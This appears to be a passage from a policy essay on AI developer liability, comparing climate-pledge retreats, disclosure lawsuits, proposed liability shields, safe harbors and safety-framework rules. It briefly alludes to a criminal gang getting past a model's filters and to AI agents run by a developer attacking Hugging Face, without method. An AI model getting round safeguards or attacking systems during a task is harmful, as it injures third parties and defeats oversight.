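Most of the well-known retreats have commercial explanations. BP and Air New Zealand, for example, were not responding to court orders when they weakened their climate plans. BP decided in February 2025 to spend more on oil and gas and less on renewable energy, at a time when investors were pressing it over its weak share price. Its chief executive said the company had gone "too far, too fast". Air New Zealand dropped its 2030 emissions target in 2024 because new aircraft were delayed and cleaner fuel was expensive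 and scarce.

Politics and law are harder to separate in finance. The six largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in the weeks before President Trump returned to office in January 2025. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left a similar alliance that month and told clients that its membership had led to legal inquiries from public officials. Texas and ten other states had just sued it and two competitors, alleging that the three firms had used their shareholdings to reduce coal production. Legal risk probably contributed to BlackRock's departure, but the risk came from opponents of climate action. The antitrust suit over AI developers' alleged agreement to slow down shows that they face the same risk.

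Many companies abandon targets without any pressure from courts. Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu studied 1,041 companies with emissions targets for 2020. About 9% missed their targets, and another 31% stopped mentioning them, so outsiders could not tell whether they had met them. Journalists had reported on only three of the failures. Because breaking these promises had almost no consequences, fear of lawsuits cannot explain why most of the companies that stopped mentioning their targets did so.

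Studies of ordinary financial disclosure have better isolated the effect of lawsuits, but their results conflict. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk examined 827 American class actions over what companies had told investors, and found that the companies disclosed less afterward. Joel Houston and colleagues compared companies before and after legal changes that made lawsuits more or less likely. They found that companies published more earnings forecasts when the risk rose and fewer when it fell, mainly when they had bad news to report. Both findings can be true, because a company sued over a forecast may stop making forecasts, while one that fears a suit for hiding bad news may publish it early. By analogy, suits over broken safety promises could discourage companies from making them, while suits over concealed incidents could encourage disclosure.

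### Laws that stop the lawsuits

Companies can also ask legislators to bar the claims. The bill in Congress would end pending climate suits, and New Zealand's plan would block claims like Mike Smith's. Congress has already protected gun makers in this way. After dozens of American cities sued them over the cost of shootings, it passed a statute in 2005 that bars most suits against the industry over crimes committed with its products. In 2025, 16 Republican attorneys general urged the Justice Department to support similar protection for energy companies.

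Even the gun statute does not protect a company that knowingly violates a law on how it sells or advertises its products. Families of people murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School used this exception to sue Remington over its rifle advertisements under Connecticut's unfair trade practices law. Remington's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. An AI statute with the same exception would block many negligence cases but still allow claims that a developer had lied about its safeguards.

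The best-developed proposal for an AI liability shield, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), would protect developers in exchange for outside supervision. The government would license several private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from tort claims, such as negligence suits, over users' misuse of their models, but would remain liable under consumer protection law. Because individual models change so often, the certifiers would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

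In the ransomware example, a certified developer could finish its month of outside testing, release the model, and owe the dead patient's family nothing after a gang got past the filters. In exchange, society would have better assurance that the testing took place. The protection from liability would not cover an accident like the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running those agents itself and no user had misused them. Ball's certifiers could also pass safety information between competitors, who might violate antitrust law by sharing it directly.

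Developers might choose the most lenient certifier. Credit rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could take their mortgage bonds to whichever agency would give them the best rating. Ball includes safeguards against this, but they would depend on a government regulator able to recognize a bad certificate. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) warns that there are too few qualified independent auditors, and that an emphasis on procedure could produce "accountability theatre".

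California's SB 813, a bill proposed in 2025, would likewise have shielded developers that complied with third-party standards. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a bill with looser conditions that June. It would protect developers from some suits over AI tools used by professionals such as doctors, if the developers published technical documentation about their models and had not been reckless. A developer could meet the documentation requirement by accurately describing weak safeguards. These proposals all predate the states' suits against OpenAI, so they were not reactions to defeat in court, but a large judgment against a developer would win them more support.

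### Making precise promises safer to make

A statute can stop developers from avoiding lawsuits by staying silent. Under SB 53, large developers already can't do what the Pathways Alliance did, because they must publish a framework and explain any material change. To prevent vague commitments as well, a legislature would have to specify more of what a framework must contain. It could require every developer to state which tests it runs before a release, who runs them, how long they take, and what result would stop the release. A company could still choose an easy test, but it could no longer avoid liability by making commitments too vague to check.

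False statements are a matter for attorneys general, who can pursue them without penalizing ambitious goals. Anthropic's safety roadmap, published alongside its policy, shows where they could draw the line. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of being able, by January 1, 2027, to find weaknesses in its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for finding them. It said it had "moderate confidence" of succeeding, so missing the goal would not have deceived anyone. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal on October 6, after comparing an automated system's results with those of its reward programs. If Anthropic had invented that comparison, an attorney general would have a good case.

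This restraint depends on who is suing. An attorney general can decide not to sue over honest failures, but a successor or a private plaintiff may still do so. Australia temporarily limits who can sue over companies' climate reports. It has required large companies to publish these reports since 2025, but for the first three years only public authorities can bring most legal claims over the more speculative parts, such as plans for cutting emissions. A similar rule for safety frameworks would let developers set ambitious goals without risking a private suit over each one they missed.

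Safe harbors, which protect a company from liability if it meets certain conditions, are the best way to keep lawsuits from leading to weaker promises. Some evidence suggests that they work. Congress passed its 1995 safe harbor for companies' forecasts partly because it feared that companies would otherwise stop publishing them. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson found that technology and drug companies published more forecasts in the following year. For AI, the condition should be a specific safeguard that an outsider has verified. Ohio took this approach to data security in 2018, when it gave businesses a defense against some data-breach claims if their written security programs met a recognized outside standard. A developer that promised a month of outside testing and completed it would then be better off in court than one that had promised nothing.

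None of these measures stops a developer from openly adopting a lower standard. Liability that doesn't depend on what the company promised would at least remove the legal advantage of doing so, and negligence law already removes part of it. AI Frontiers describes a Rhode Island bill that would have let people recover damages if they were injured by an AI system they weren't using. The developer would have been liable, however careful it had been, if the system's actions would have counted as negligent or intentional in a human. Under that rule, a developer couldn't use a vague framework as a defense, and publishing a precise one would add little to its legal risk.

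Both kinds of liability require an injury first. If competition lowers the standard, as Anthropic says, developers need a minimum that applies to all of them. Anthropic writes in its policy that its industry-wide recommendations would work best if third parties judged every relevant developer's safety arguments. Amodei now proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves. If Congress passed such a law, Anthropic could no longer cite an American competitor's weaker safeguards to justify relaxing its own below the legal minimum, though it could still cite a Chinese competitor's.
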